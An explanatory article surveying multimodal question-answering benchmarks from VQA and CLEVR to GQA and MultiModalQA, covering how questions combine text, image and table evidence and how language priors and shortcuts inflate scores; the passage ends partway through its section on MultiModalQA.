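# Multimodal question answering as a test of whether models combine evidence from text, images and other sources

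## What it means to combine partial evidence from several modalities

In multimodal question answering, a model answers questions using images, tables, sound or video as well as written text. Researchers have built tests of this since 2014, at first with questions about a single photograph and later with questions whose answers are spread across many documents and pictures. They use these tests to rank models, and also as indirect evidence of whether a model can combine information in different forms when no single piece is enough to answer the question.

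### Basic terms

A modality is a form in which information reaches a model, such as text, an image, a table, speech or video. Liang, Zadeh and Morency (2022), in *Foundations and Trends in Multimodal Machine Learning*, use the word more broadly, for any way of perceiving or expressing a natural phenomenon. Their modalities range from raw, such as a microphone recording, to abstract, such as the words extracted from it. Researchers have not settled on one list of modalities. *Modality Maturity Index* (2026), a benchmark (a shared set of test items) for models that can also produce pictures and sound, has five: text, audio, image, video and document. *MultiModalQA* (Talmor, Yoran and colleagues, 2021), a collection of questions built from Wikipedia, counts tables as a modality alongside text and images. The same railway timetable can therefore be classed as a table, a document or an image,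 depending on the benchmark and the file format.

A multimodal model is a large model that takes text and images, and sometimes sound or video, as input and answers in text. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the same definition and puts systems that generate pictures or video in separate classes.

In visual question answering (VQA), the simplest form of the task, a model receives one image and one written question about it, and writes an answer. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu et al., 2015) proposed this free-form version, with questions such as how many slices of pizza there are or whether it appears to be raining. Some of the questions also require ordinary knowledge that no photograph contains, such as what sound the pictured animal makes.

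VQA gives the model the picture, but in an open-domain setting the model must find the evidence itself, in a large collection or on the web. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (2020) compares this to an open-book exam. In closed-book answering, the model has only what it learned in training. Test makers usually record which documents and images a question requires, known as its gold evidence. In MultiModalQA, for instance, each question comes with ten paragraphs, of which one or two are gold and the others are distractors that a search program picked because they resemble the question. This record lets researchers distinguish a model that never found the right page from one that found it and misread it.

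A hop is one step in a chain of reasoning. Talmor and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to know when a famous painting with two touching fingers was finished, but has forgotten its name. Going from the look of the painting to its name is one hop, and going from the name to the date is another. *CrossModalQA* (Cai, Hong and colleagues, 2026) defines the count exactly. It represents the evidence for a question as a network of images and named things, and counts the links on the shortest path from the answer to the farthest piece of evidence. This measures the length of the longest chain but not the number of chains, so a question that requires comparing several pictures can have few hops and still be hard. Such questions were the hardest in the test for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which answered 29.2% of them correctly even when given all the gold evidence.

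### Four ways to spread the evidence

Suppose a photo shows a train standing at platform 3, and a table lists departures: 9:05 from platform 1, 9:40 from platform 2, 9:15 from platform 3. The question is when the train in the photo leaves, and the three times are the options. Someone with only the photo or only the table has a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly, because the photo shows no times and the table doesn't show which platform the train is at. Someone with both can look up platform 3 in the table and be certain that the answer is 9:15.

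Small changes to the photo and the table move the evidence around. A station clock-board in the photo might display the departure time, or a caption on the table might mention that the train in the photo is at platform 3. That gives four cases, with these chances of a correct answer:

| What the photo shows | What the table contains | Photo alone | Table alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A board reading 9:15 | Three times, and a caption naming platform 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
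| A board reading 9:15 | Three times, no caption | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| A train, platform number hidden | Three times, and a caption naming platform 3 | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| A train at platform 3, no board | Three times, no caption | 33% | 33% | 100% |

As the last column shows, a model can score perfectly on the full question in all four cases, but only the bottom row requires it to combine the sources. Researchers call the top row redundancy, the middle two uniqueness, and the bottom one synergy, meaning information about the answer that is available only from the two sources together. In *Multimodal Fusion Interactions*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) distinguish these cases by comparing the answers of one person who sees only the first source, another who sees only the second, and a third who sees both.

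Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (*Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, 2026) applied the idea to 3,000 questions from three widely used image benchmarks. They kept only questions that at least two of three people could answer when shown everything. Five people then tried each question with the image and answer options but no question text, and another five tried it with the question text and options but no image. If three of the five answered correctly, the researchers counted that condition as sufficient.

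Some questions are redundant, meaning that either the text or the image is enough to answer them. One asks for the capital of Wyoming beside a map with Wyoming highlighted, and either the state's name or the map leads to Cheyenne. Another asks which object in a photo has a green blanket on its back, with a bicycle, a car, a horse and a building as options. People who see only the text pick the horse because it is the only option with a back that could hold a blanket, and people who see only the photo pick it because mounted horses fill the frame. Neither group has matched a blanket to an animal, which is what the question seems to test.

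Whether a question needs two sources also depends on who is answering. Someone who never learned Wyoming's capital cannot get it from the name, and a traveller who knows the timetable by heart needs only the photo of the train. A model that has memorised much of the web will therefore need two sources for fewer questions than the people who labelled them. However, the human labels can also understate how many questions need two sources, because lucky guesses make a single source look sufficient when it is not. Five people guessing independently among the three train times would produce at least three correct answers 21% of the time, and some of Zhang and colleagues' questions have only two options, where guessing would produce a correct majority half the time. Agreement among the labellers was moderate, at 0.56 for the image condition and 0.63 for the text condition on a scale where 0 is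 chance and 1 is complete agreement.

*Compose and Fuse* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of this by using a simpler version of the same scheme with invented facts. It puts a sentence like "Erin is friendly" into text, speech and a simple diagram at once, or into only one of them. In other cases, it spreads three facts about Erin across the three forms and adds a rule that applies only if all three hold. Because the facts are invented, nobody can know them beforehand. The paper also includes a case that the four-way scheme doesn't cover, in which the sources lead to different conclusions and the model has to favour one.

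### When the answer is easy to guess

The one-in-three figures assume that each time is equally likely to be right. If a benchmark had 1,000 train questions, all of the bottom-row kind, and 9:15 were the correct answer to 700 of them, a model that always answered 9:15 would score 70% without using the photos or the table.

A language prior is the answer that a question's wording makes likely before the model sees any image. In the train benchmark, the prior is an accident of how the test was built. In other cases it reflects the world. Zhang and colleagues found that people can answer a question about the colour of a sidewalk without the picture, because sidewalks are mostly gray. This is a kind of knowledge, but it would give the wrong answer for a sidewalk painted blue. The text makes the answer likely without containing it, and a score does not distinguish between the two. Strong priors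 can also affect training. *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization* (2018) points out that a model can learn to ignore the image and lose little by it.

Always answering 9:15 is a shortcut, because it often gives the right answer without using the ability the test is meant to measure. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. At another station, where the three times come up equally often, the accuracy of the 9:15 rule drops from 70% to 33%, while a model that reads platform numbers keeps its score.

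The usual check is a text-only baseline, the score a model gets from the question and options with no image. For the lopsided train benchmark it is 70%, and other scores have to be interpreted against it. If a model scores 85% by correctly reading both the photo and the table on a random share of the questions and answering 9:15 on the rest, that share must be one half, since half of 100% plus half of 70% is 85%. On a balanced benchmark, where the fallback is a one-in-three guess, the same 85% would mean the model read both sources on about 78% of the questions.

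Modality ablation turns this into a test of a particular model by removing or blanking one modality and measuring how far the score falls. *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?* (2021) argues that if a model relies on an input, removing that input must change its performance, so if nothing changes, the model has not learned to use it. A drop, however, does not prove that the model combined evidence. Hiding the photo in the second row of the table above lowers the score from 100% to 33% because the photo alone held the answer. To show that a question requires both sources, researchers have to remove each in turn, see both scores drop, and know what score guessing alone would give.

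Attimonelli, De Bellis and colleagues (2026), in *Do Composed Image Retrieval Benchmarks Require Multimodal Composition?*, tested whether one modality is enough in a related task. A user supplies a picture and a written change, such as a request for three bottles of soft drink, and the system searches thousands of images for one that fits. The researchers ran eleven systems with the full request, with the text and a black rectangle in place of the picture, and with the picture alone. They counted a request as having a shortcut if any system placed the right image in its top ten using only one modality. On the four benchmarks they tried, between 32.2% and 83.6% of requests had a shortcut, even though the task appears to require both modalities. Chance explains very little of this, because the galleries contain more than 18,000 images.

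Removing the shortcuts left many flawed requests. Annotators examined 4,741 of those that remained and found only 1,689 well formed. In the others, the wording was garbled, the target did not match, or many images would have fitted equally well. Broken questions also can't be answered from either source alone, so that failure is weak evidence that a question needs both. Zhang and colleagues guard against this by first keeping only the questions that people can solve when given all the sources.

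### Two senses of combining

Zhang and colleagues' examples of synergy include a photo of a room and a question about the colour of the chair next to the blue couch. Both are needed because the question identifies the relevant chair and the photo shows its colour. *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the same criterion. One of its examples of a strongly cross-modal item is a question about numbers in a pictured table, which cannot be answered if either the table or the question is missing.

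A model combines text and image in a weak sense when it reads a question about a picture and looks at the picture. It uses the text only to know what to look for, so almost any question about a picture requires this kind of combining, provided the answer is hard to guess. The train question requires more. After understanding the wording, the model must still join two facts, the platform from the photo and the time from the table. Combining in the strong sense means joining facts from separate sources, and a question that requires this across at least two modalities is a cross-modal question.

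Benchmarks with similar names differ in whether they require models to combine evidence. In *ManyModalQA*, Hannan, Jain and Bansal (2020) collected questions that come with text, images and tables, but one of these always holds the whole answer. The difficulty is working out which one, and a model could get every question right without combining two facts. In *MultiModalQA*, about a third of the questions require more than one modality. One asks whether, among the actor Ben Piazza's films, the one featuring Sylvester Stallone's son came before the one with half a woman's face on its poster. Text identifies the first film, a set of posters the second, and a table gives the years. *MERRIN* (2026), a test in which models search the web, instructs question writers to combine a fact findable in text with a detail visible only in an image or video. It also tells them to avoid anything that a caption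 gives away, since a model could then answer the visual half of the question from text.

Average scores can mislead even with questions of this kind. Cai and colleagues wrote each of their questions to require both articles and images. GPT-4o answered 24.3% correctly closed-book, 49.8% with the gold articles, 50.2% with the gold images and 66.1% with both. These averages resemble the bottom row of the train table, but they mix different kinds of question. On questions whose reasoning starts from something visible and ends in a written fact, GPT-4o scored 75.7% with the articles alone and 77.3% with both. On questions that start in text and end in something visible, it scored 66.6% with the images alone, slightly more than with both. For each of the five kinds of question in the test, its score with the better single modality was either higher than its score with both or within two points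 of it. A test in which articles were enough for half the questions and images for the other half would produce much the same averages.

The likely reason is that gold evidence removes some of the reasoning the model is supposed to do. Cai and colleagues point out that a gold image directly shows the building or bird that the model should have to work out. The same seems to apply to articles. If the question describes a bird by its markings and the model receives only the article about that bird, it no longer has to recognise the markings. In the train example, the equivalent would be a timetable showing only the row for platform 3.

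## Questions about a single image and the language prior, 2014 to 2019

The first tests of visual question answering gave a model one picture and one question, with no other sources to find or read. The survey *Visual Question Answering* (Kafle and Kanan, 2016) dates the first dataset to 2014. Researchers hoped that even this small task would show whether a machine understands what it sees. Over the next five years, much of their work went into explaining how models could score well without looking closely at the picture.

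### A Turing test for vision

In computer vision at the time, understanding a scene mostly meant correctly labelling each region or pixel of a photo. In *A Multi-World Approach to Question Answering about Real-World Scenes*, Malinowski and Fritz (2014) proposed question answering as a more demanding measure, arguing that it tests perception, language and deduction together. They presented their dataset, DAQUAR, as a modern attempt at a Turing test for vision, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether its conversation could pass for a person's. DAQUAR has 1,449 photos of indoor scenes and 12,468 questions with answers, all written by five in-house participants. An answer had to be a basic colour, a number, one of 894 kinds of object, or a set of these. Participants could otherwise ask what they liked, and some questions required information that the photo didn't show. According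 to *Towards a Visual Turing Challenge* (2014), some annotators used common sense to fill in the missing parts of an object.

Malinowski and Fritz's program turned a photo into a list of facts giving each object's kind, colour and position. It then translated the question into a logical expression and computed the answer from the list. Even when people had supplied the object labels, it answered only 7.9% of the human-written questions correctly. Always giving the most common answer scored 4.4%, and people scored 50.2%. On simple template questions, such as how many cabinets are in a picture, the program scored about 60% with human labels and 11.25% when a vision program did the labelling, so most of its errors on these questions came from the vision program. Partial credit for near-synonyms such as "carton" and "box" raised the human score only to 50.8%, which suggests that people disagreed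 about more than wording.

*Visual Turing test for computer vision systems* (Geman et al., 2015) describes a test made up of yes/no questions. A program proposes the questions one at a time, and a human operator either supplies the right answer or rejects the question as ambiguous. The system under test answers, learns the correct answer, and gets the next question. In an example from Brown University's announcement of the work (2015), the system is asked whether there is a person in one part of a photo, whether someone else is there too, and whether the two are talking. The questions have a fixed form, so the system needs no language skills. The program also picks questions for which, given the answers so far, yes and no are about equally likely, so guessing gives roughly 50% accuracy and there is no language prior to exploit. Stuart Geman, one of the designers, said, "As researchers, we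 tend to 'teach to the test,'" and suggested moving the test just out of reach of current systems.

VQA, the dataset that the field adopted, gave up this control over the questions. Agrawal and colleagues let people ask whatever they liked about more than 250,000 images. They introduced it with the term "AI-complete", which researchers use for problems so broad that solving one would amount to solving artificial intelligence. They found captioning inadequate as such a task because a rough idea of the scene and common word sequences were enough to produce a reasonable caption. An ideal task, they wrote, should require knowledge from more than one field and have a well-defined numerical score. They offered VQA as a task of this kind. This is a weaker claim than saying that a system with a high VQA score would be generally intelligent. A task can also meet both conditions while many questions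 in its dataset can be answered from the language alone, and the score counts those questions like any others.

### Collecting and scoring VQA

The main part of VQA consists of 204,721 photos from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and 614,163 questions about them. A smaller part uses 50,000 clip-art scenes, so that researchers could study reasoning without the difficulty of recognising objects in real photos. Online workers wrote three questions for each image. They were instructed to ask something that any person looking at the image could easily answer but that would stump a smart robot able to name objects, places, colours and facial expressions. Ten other workers answered each question in a brief phrase, and about 89% of the answers were a single word.

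Before averaging, a model's answer gets full credit if at least three of the ten workers gave exactly that answer, and a third of the credit for each matching worker if fewer did. A worker's answer can be compared only with the other nine, so Agrawal and colleagues average every score, for people and models alike, over the ten ways of leaving one worker out. If three of the ten said "tan", leaving out one of those three leaves two matches, which scores 67%, and leaving out any of the other seven leaves three, which scores 100%. The average is 0.3 × 67% + 0.7 × 100%, or 90%. An answer that only one worker gave scores 30%, one that two gave scores 60%, and one that four or more gave scores 100%.

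This rule is a simple way to handle disagreement, but it has odd effects. If five workers say yes and five say no, either answer gets full marks, whatever the image shows. If all ten give different answers, no model can score above 30% on that question. Answers must match exactly after some tidying of case and punctuation, so "joyful" gets no marks when everyone wrote "happy". People scored 83.3% overall and 95.8% on yes/no questions. Their score measures how often one person agrees with nine others, so a model could beat it by always giving the most popular answer, even if it saw nothing in the images that people miss.

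### What the question alone gave away

Agrawal and colleagues' best model converted the photo into a list of numbers, using a network trained to recognise objects, and converted the question into another list, using a network that read it word by word. It multiplied the two lists together and chose one of the 1,000 most common answers in the training data. They also trained a version without the photo, and asked people to answer without seeing the image. These were the scores, in per cent:

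| Who answered, and from what | Yes/no | Number | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, question only | 67.6 | 25.8 | 21.2 | 40.8 |
| Model, question only | 78.4 | 34.7 | 30.0 | 50.4 |
| Model, question and photo | 80.5 | 36.8 | 43.1 | 57.8 |
| People, question and photo | 95.8 | 83.4 | 72.7 | 83.3 |

When neither could see the photo, the model outscored people on every type of question. Its advantage came from training on hundreds of thousands of answers from the same source, which taught it what VQA's question writers tended to ask about, rather than from better general knowledge. Adding the photo raised its score by about 13 points on questions with varied answers, but by only two on yes/no and number questions. On questions beginning "how many", the photo lowered the score from 43.8% to 40.3%. The model's overall score of 57.8% was therefore much closer to that of a good guesser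 than to that of a person who could see the photo.

Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, measured patterns in the answers that made guessing work. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many", and "yes" to 98% of those beginning "Is there a clock". For questions beginning "Do you see a", answering "yes" without reading the rest of the question was correct 87% of the time.

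Some of this reflects the world, or at least what people photograph. The yes answers come largely from how Agrawal and colleagues collected the questions. Workers could see the picture as they wrote, and people rarely ask whether there is a clock tower in a picture unless they can see one. Telling workers to write questions that required the image did not help, because each question did require the image for someone who had never seen the rest of the dataset. The shortcut exists only across thousands of questions, so no single worker could notice it.

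### Two similar photos for each question

To make the answer to each question uncertain, Goyal and colleagues found a second photo, similar to the first, for which the answer was different. Making yes and no equally common overall would not have removed the shortcut, since a model could still learn that questions about clocks usually have the answer yes and "is the man standing" usually has the answer no.

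To build VQA v2, researchers began with a photo, a question and its answer, and used a network to find the 24 photos most similar to the original. A worker looked through these for one that fitted the question but had a different answer. Anything the question took for granted had to be true of the new photo, so "What is the woman doing?" needed a photo with a woman in it. Ten new workers then answered the question for the chosen photo, and their most common answer became the correct one. VQA v2 has about 1.1 million photo-question pairs, nearly twice as many as the original VQA dataset.

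For 22% of the questions, workers found no suitable photo among the 24. Often the object in question was so small in the original photo that the similar photos did not contain it. Sometimes the photo they needed showed something rare, such as a banana that is not yellow. In about 9% of cases, the new majority answer matched the old one. The pairing still spread the answers out considerably. For example, baseball and tennis remained the most common sports, but skiing, surfing and frisbee took a larger share.

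Goyal and colleagues then took models trained on the original dataset and tested them on the balanced one. The strongest was MCB, which won the 2016 VQA Challenge and gives more weight to the parts of a photo that matter for the question. Its accuracy fell from 60.4% to 54.2%, and a text-only model's fell from 48.2% to 41.4%. MCB's accuracy fell most on yes/no questions, from 81.2% to 70.4%. After retraining on the full balanced dataset, MCB recovered to 59.1% overall, and the text-only model reached 43.0%.

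When trained and tested on the balanced dataset, MCB scored almost as well as it had on the original, but more of its score depended on the photo. Its lead over the text-only model was 12.2 points on the original dataset and 16.1 points when both models were trained and tested on the balanced one.

Pairs also make it possible to test whether a model's answer changes with the photo. The correct answers to a pair are meant to differ, so a model that gives the same answer twice is normally wrong at least once. One attention-based model, trained on the original data, gave identical answers to 59.9% of the pairs and got both photos right in only 13.5%. After training on the balanced data, it gave identical answers to 49.4% and got both right in 17.7%. So a model that answered more than half of individual questions correctly got both photos in a pair right less than one time in five. Getting both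 right is closer to what people would expect "can answer the question" to mean.

### Different answers in training and test

Pairing weakened the language prior, but each type of question still had similar common answers in training and test, so models could still score better by learning those patterns. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) introduced VQA-CP v1 and v2 (CP stands for "changing priors"). These datasets contain the same photos and questions as the corresponding VQA datasets, but divide them so that the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test.

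VQA-CP was made by pooling the training and validation questions of the VQA dataset and grouping them by opening words and answer. "What color is the dog?" with the answer "white" went into the same group as "What color is the plate?" with the answer "white", while the same question about a black dog went into another group. Each whole group then went to either training or test, so no combination of opening words and answer appeared in both. Nearly all the words needed for the test still appeared somewhere in training. If the "white" group was in training and the "black" group in test, a model could have learned what black looks like from other questions, but it would have learned to expect answers such as "white" after "What color is the". Among questions about sport in VQA-CP v1, the most common answer was tennis in training and skiing in test.

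Every existing model tested did much worse on the new split. On v2, MCB's accuracy dropped from 59.7% to 36.3%, and a text-only model's dropped from 43.0% to 16.0%. A model with an attention mechanism narrowly beat one built from small reusable modules on the ordinary split but lost to it on the new one.

The two repairs look quite different when the text-only and full scores stand side by side:

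| Trained on | Tested on | Text-only model | MCB | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original VQA | Original VQA | 48.21 | 60.36 | 12.15 |
| Original VQA | VQA v2 | 41.40 | 54.22 | 12.82 |
| VQA v2 | VQA v2 | 43.01 | 59.14 | 16.13 |
| VQA-CP v2 | VQA-CP v2 | 15.95 | 36.33 | 20.38 |

Although MCB's accuracy fell by more than 23 points on VQA-CP, its lead over the text-only model was larger than on any other split. It was using the photo, but the answer patterns it had learned from the wording of questions often outweighed what the photo showed. Its accuracy fell from 51.8% to 40.6% on questions with varied answers and from 37.5% to 12.0% on number questions. The text-only model scored 11.6% on number questions, so most of MCB's apparent ability to count came from learning which numbers were common answers. On yes/no questions MCB scored 41.0%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

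A score below a coin toss should raise doubts about the test as well as the model. Because VQA-CP moves whole groups of questions together, questions with a particular opening might all have the answer "no" in training and "yes" in the test. A model trained on them has learned something false about the test, and a person taught the same thing would also do badly. Hudson and Manning (2019), in *GQA*, objected on these grounds that VQA-CP penalises models, "maybe unjustly", for learning real properties of their training data. An educated guess is sensible when there is nothing better to go on. The objection is a good reason not to treat MCB's 36.3% as a measure of how well it sees, but it is weaker against the conclusion Agrawal and colleagues drew, that models preferred the guess even when the photo contradicted it.

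Their own remedy was a model that separates what a question asks about from the type of answer it calls for. One part finds the relevant region of the image and recognises what is there. It receives the question only after a simple rule has removed the opening words, so it cannot learn to associate "what color" with white. Another part predicts the type of answer, such as a colour, and a final step picks the recognised property that matches that type. This model did significantly better on VQA-CP than the attention network it was built on.

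### Questions generated from a program

Both repairs started from questions that people had written, with no record of the reasoning each one required. When a model failed, researchers could not tell whether it had missed the object, misread the question or reasoned incorrectly. Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016), in *CLEVR*, generated the images and questions themselves to have that record. The name alludes to Clever Hans, a horse of the 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from people watching him.

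Each CLEVR image shows three to ten objects on a plain surface. Each object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, large or small, in shiny metal or matte rubber, and in one of eight colours. The program that generates the scene records the position of every object. Every question has its own program, a list of elementary operations that computes the answer from the scene. For "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?", the program starts from all the objects, keeps the cylinders, checks that there is exactly one, collects everything behind it, keeps the cubes, checks again that there is exactly one, and returns its colour. The dataset has 100,000 images and almost a million questions, which are generated from 90 program templates.

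To remove the language prior, Johnson and colleagues discarded generated questions until the answers within each template were about equally common. This worked well for questions about a single property. A text-only model scored about 50% on size, 12.5% on colour, 50% on material and 33.3% on shape, which matches random guessing among two, eight, two and three options. It worked less well for counting, where the text-only model still reached 42%, since small numbers are bound to be more common in scenes with at most ten objects.

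In these tests, the best models of 2016, which could focus on parts of the image, found a described object and named its properties fairly reliably. On questions that compared a property of two objects, such as whether a cube is the same size as a sphere, every model scored about 50%, no better than chance. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the models could not hold one object's properties in memory while inspecting the other. When a question had two separate strands to be joined at the end, the best model scored 74%, against 92% when the same number of steps formed a single chain. These failures are a small version, within one picture, of the difficulty of combining evidence from different sources.

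Longer questions were no harder than short ones. Johnson and colleagues explained this by showing that models could answer some long questions without following every step. If a scene has two cubes and both are brown, a model can ignore the cylinder in "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" and still answer correctly. When the researchers removed the unnecessary steps and measured the length of what was left, accuracy fell as length increased. Counting hops from a question's wording can therefore overstate the reasoning a model has to do, even when a program generated the question and recorded every step.

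Spatial questions had a similar weakness. The purple cube in front of a yellow sphere is often also the purple cube in the front half of the picture, so a model that treats "in front" as a region of the image can find it without locating the sphere. When Johnson and colleagues excluded the questions that could be solved this way, the best model did significantly worse at naming objects' properties. On counting questions, no model beat the text-only baseline.

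They also trained models on scenes in which cubes came in four colours and cylinders in the other four, then swapped the colours for the test. The best model's accuracy on the colour of cubes and cylinders fell from 85% to 51%, while its accuracy on spheres, which came in all eight colours in both training and test, stayed about the same. The model could name "red" and "cube", but it had also learned that cubes are not red. This is the same failure as in VQA-CP, except that the habit depends on an object's shape instead of the wording of the question.

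Johnson and colleagues warned that a high score on CLEVR was not a goal in itself, since a hand-built system with knowledge of CLEVR's simple world might do well and be useless elsewhere. CLEVR has only 96 kinds of object, made from two sizes, two materials, three shapes and eight colours. Hudson and Manning argued that a model could memorise so few combinations, and they set out to ask CLEVR-style questions about real photographs.

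### Consistency, plausibility and grounding

GQA uses 113,018 photos with scene graphs, which are diagrams of the objects in each photo, their properties and their relations. People had drawn these up for an earlier dataset, Visual Genome. Hudson and Manning cleaned the graphs, then used a program to fill in 524 sentence patterns with information from them. Some of the patterns came from questions in the original VQA. A simple reference such as "the apple" can become "the apple to the left of the white refrigerator", which adds a reasoning step. The program produced more than 22 million questions, each with a record of its reasoning steps.

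Hudson and Manning argued in their 2019 GQA paper that VQA v2 had kept too much of the language prior. They reported that 29% of its questions lacked a proper pair, and that text-only models still answered 67% of its yes/no questions and 27% of its open ones correctly. Each GQA question came with a program specifying its reasoning steps, which let them reduce the prior directly. They grouped questions by what was being asked about, such as the colour of apples, and discarded questions with the most common answers until the distribution was flatter. They kept the order of the answers, so if red was the most common colour for apples before, it still was afterwards. This left 1.7 million questions.

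On GQA, a text-only model scored 41.1% and the winner of the 2017 VQA challenge scored 49.7%. Hudson and Manning's own model, MAC, then among the best on CLEVR, scored 54.1%, while people scored 89.3%. Reasoning that worked on CLEVR's coloured blocks had evidently not carried over to photographs, although these scores don't separate failures of reasoning from failures to recognise thousands of real things.

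Hudson and Manning also wanted to know how models reached their correct answers, so they used the records of reasoning steps to define several measures besides accuracy.

Consistency measures how often a model that answers a question correctly also answers the questions that follow from it. If there is a red apple to the left of the white plate, then the plate is to the right of the apple, and there is a red fruit to the left of the plate. The score is the share of these follow-up questions answered correctly, averaged over all the questions the model got right. People scored 98.4% and MAC 81.6%, so MAC contradicted its own correct answers nearly one time in five. High consistency is harder to achieve by guessing than high accuracy, but guessing still helps. The text-only model reached 68.7%, perhaps because many of the follow-up questions are yes-or-no questions.

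Plausibility measures whether an answer makes sense for the question. Red and green are plausible colours for an apple because both occur with apples somewhere in the dataset, but purple is not. MAC scored 84.5%, below the text-only model's 87.3%, while people scored 97.2%. A model can do well through the language prior alone, because the measure depends only on what is usual for the kind of thing in question. Hudson and Manning reasonably treated a low score as a sign of poor comprehension, but a high score is little evidence that a model has used the photo.

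Grounding applies to models that assign weights to parts of an image before answering, and measures how much of the weight falls on the region that the question or answer refers to. MAC scored 82.2%, but its score fell to 43% when Hudson and Manning divided the image into a coarse grid instead of objects. A high grounding score shows that a model weighted the right region, but not that it got the right fact from it. MAC's accuracy was only 54.1%, which suggests that it often weighted the right region and still got the wrong fact.

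Hudson and Manning also tested whether learning from generated questions helps with questions that people write. MAC trained on GQA scored 52.1% on VQA, and 60.5% after some further training on VQA questions. Trained on VQA from the start, it scored 68.3%. They took the 52.1% as evidence that their questions were realistic, since a simple model trained on VQA itself scored only 51.6%. But training on GQA's millions of generated questions still left MAC 16 points below its score when trained on VQA. Some of that gap was unavoidable, because GQA's list of possible answers covers only about 71% of VQA's. Transfer in the other direction was worse, with MAC trained on VQA scoring 39.8% on GQA.

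### VQA v2 in 2026

Scores on human-written questions kept rising after 2019. *From Image to Language* (2023), a survey, reports close to 60% on the original VQA for the first neural models and about 84% on VQA v2 for the best models of 2023. People had scored 83.3% on the original dataset. The survey also reports that the best models did far worse zero-shot, with no special training on the task. So some of the 84% came from learning how VQA's annotators phrase things and which answers they favour.

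*Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (Sheng, Singh and colleagues, 2021) noted that scores on VQA v2 were starting to approach human accuracy, but people could still find questions that models got wrong. The researchers had people question a leading model about images and look, for each image, for a question it answered incorrectly. A wide range of other models also did poorly on these questions. Questions chosen for being hard will lower any score, but these were chosen using only one model, so the weaknesses were not peculiar to that system.

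VQA v2 is still used, though in narrower roles. *MCD* (2026), a study of how multimodal models learn from a few worked examples in the prompt, describes it as widely adopted for checking whether models can pick up the expected answer format from such examples. VQA v2 no longer separates models well, probably partly because of its scoring rule. When annotators disagree, several answers may earn full marks or none may, so the last points on the scale depend more on matching the majority's wording than on reading the image more accurately. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) tried to make a clean test from the dataset by relabelling a subset by hand, keeping the pairs of photos together and rejecting any pair in which either photo was ambiguous. It used only yes/no questions, on the grounds that open questions often have several correct answers.

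Model size makes less difference on VQA v2 than one would expect. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares a model with seven billion parameters to one with 500 million on 2,000 samples from the test. The larger model led by only 7.8 points, which suggests that the test has little room left to distinguish the strongest models. The language prior also persists. The study attributes 20.4% of the larger model's failures on VQA v2 to prior bias, against 4.2% of the smaller model's, so the model with the stronger command of language was misled more often by usual answers.

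In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) examined 18 widely used image benchmarks, which did not include VQA v2, GQA or CLEVR. Even in these newer tests, 12 current models averaged above 90% on 49.7% of the 23,250 questions. Yuan and colleagues removed the questions that models could answer from the text alone, then those that nearly every model got right. Together these made up about 62% of the total. On the 7,262 questions left after a final check for faulty items, the best of 27 models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 66.8% across seven types of skill.

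## Questions whose evidence is split between text, tables and images, 2019 to 2026

For most early VQA questions, the picture held nearly everything a model had to look up, and the question itself was the only text. Hannan and colleagues thought this made poor use of text. Someone with a question about the United States might open its Wikipedia page, which has paragraphs, tables and images, without knowing which contains the answer. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers built datasets that came closer to this situation.

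### Outside knowledge, unknown modalities and tables

*OK-VQA* (2019) still pairs each question with a single photo, but answering also requires knowledge that the photo doesn't provide. A picture of a fire hydrant, for example, doesn't show which kind of vehicle uses it. According to the survey *Natural Language Understanding and Inference with MLLM in Visual Question Answering* (2024), workers wrote 14,055 such questions about 14,031 COCO photos, and five other workers answered each one. The dataset's creators deleted questions whose answer came up more than five times, which limited what a model could gain by guessing common answers. The best VQA models of the time scored much lower on OK-VQA than on the usual tests. However, a model trained on much of the web can already have the missing knowledge, so many OK-VQA questions don't require it to consult any source besides the photo.

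ManyModalQA has 10,190 questions about Wikipedia pages. The answer is in the text for 3,789 of them, in a table for 3,528 and in an image for 2,873. Hannan and colleagues told workers to write questions that would fool a robot about where to look. For example, "What color are communion clothes typically dyed?" sounds like a question about a picture but is answered in the text, while "In 1824 how many electoral votes did Mississippi have?" sounds like a question about a table but is answered in an image. Their system chose a modality and then ran an existing question-answering model for it. It got 39.73% right, compared with 91.58% for people.

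Hannan and colleagues also tried to collect questions that could be answered only by combining text, table and image. They gave up because crowd workers found such questions extremely hard to write.

*HybridQA* (2020) combined text and tables, but not images, in about 70,000 questions. Each row of a table describes one thing, such as an athlete, and links to Wikipedia passages with more detail. The answer is in a passage for 56.4% of the questions, according to *S³HQA* (2023). *MuGER²* (2022) reports that a system given only the tables answered 8.3% of the test questions exactly right, one given only the passages answered 19.1%, and DocHopper, which used both, answered 46.3%. These were different systems, so the missing source may not account for the whole gap. Even when the answer was a table cell, the table-only system found it just 14.2% of the time, probably because the question often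 identifies the row by something that only a passage mentions.

### How MultiModalQA joins simple questions

Talmor and colleagues avoided the problem that had stopped Hannan and colleagues. They collected simple questions about one modality each and used a program to join them, so workers did not have to invent cross-modal questions themselves.

Talmor and colleagues started from the roughly three million tables in English Wikipedia, of which about 700,000 had between 10 and 25 rows and at least three associated images. Most of the images came from the Wikipedia pages that the table entries link to. For instance, a list of an actor's films leads to the films' posters. They took paragraphs from existing reading tests and attached each one to a table when a question about it in the test mentioned something the table listed. The table therefore connects otherwise unrelated images and paragraphs.

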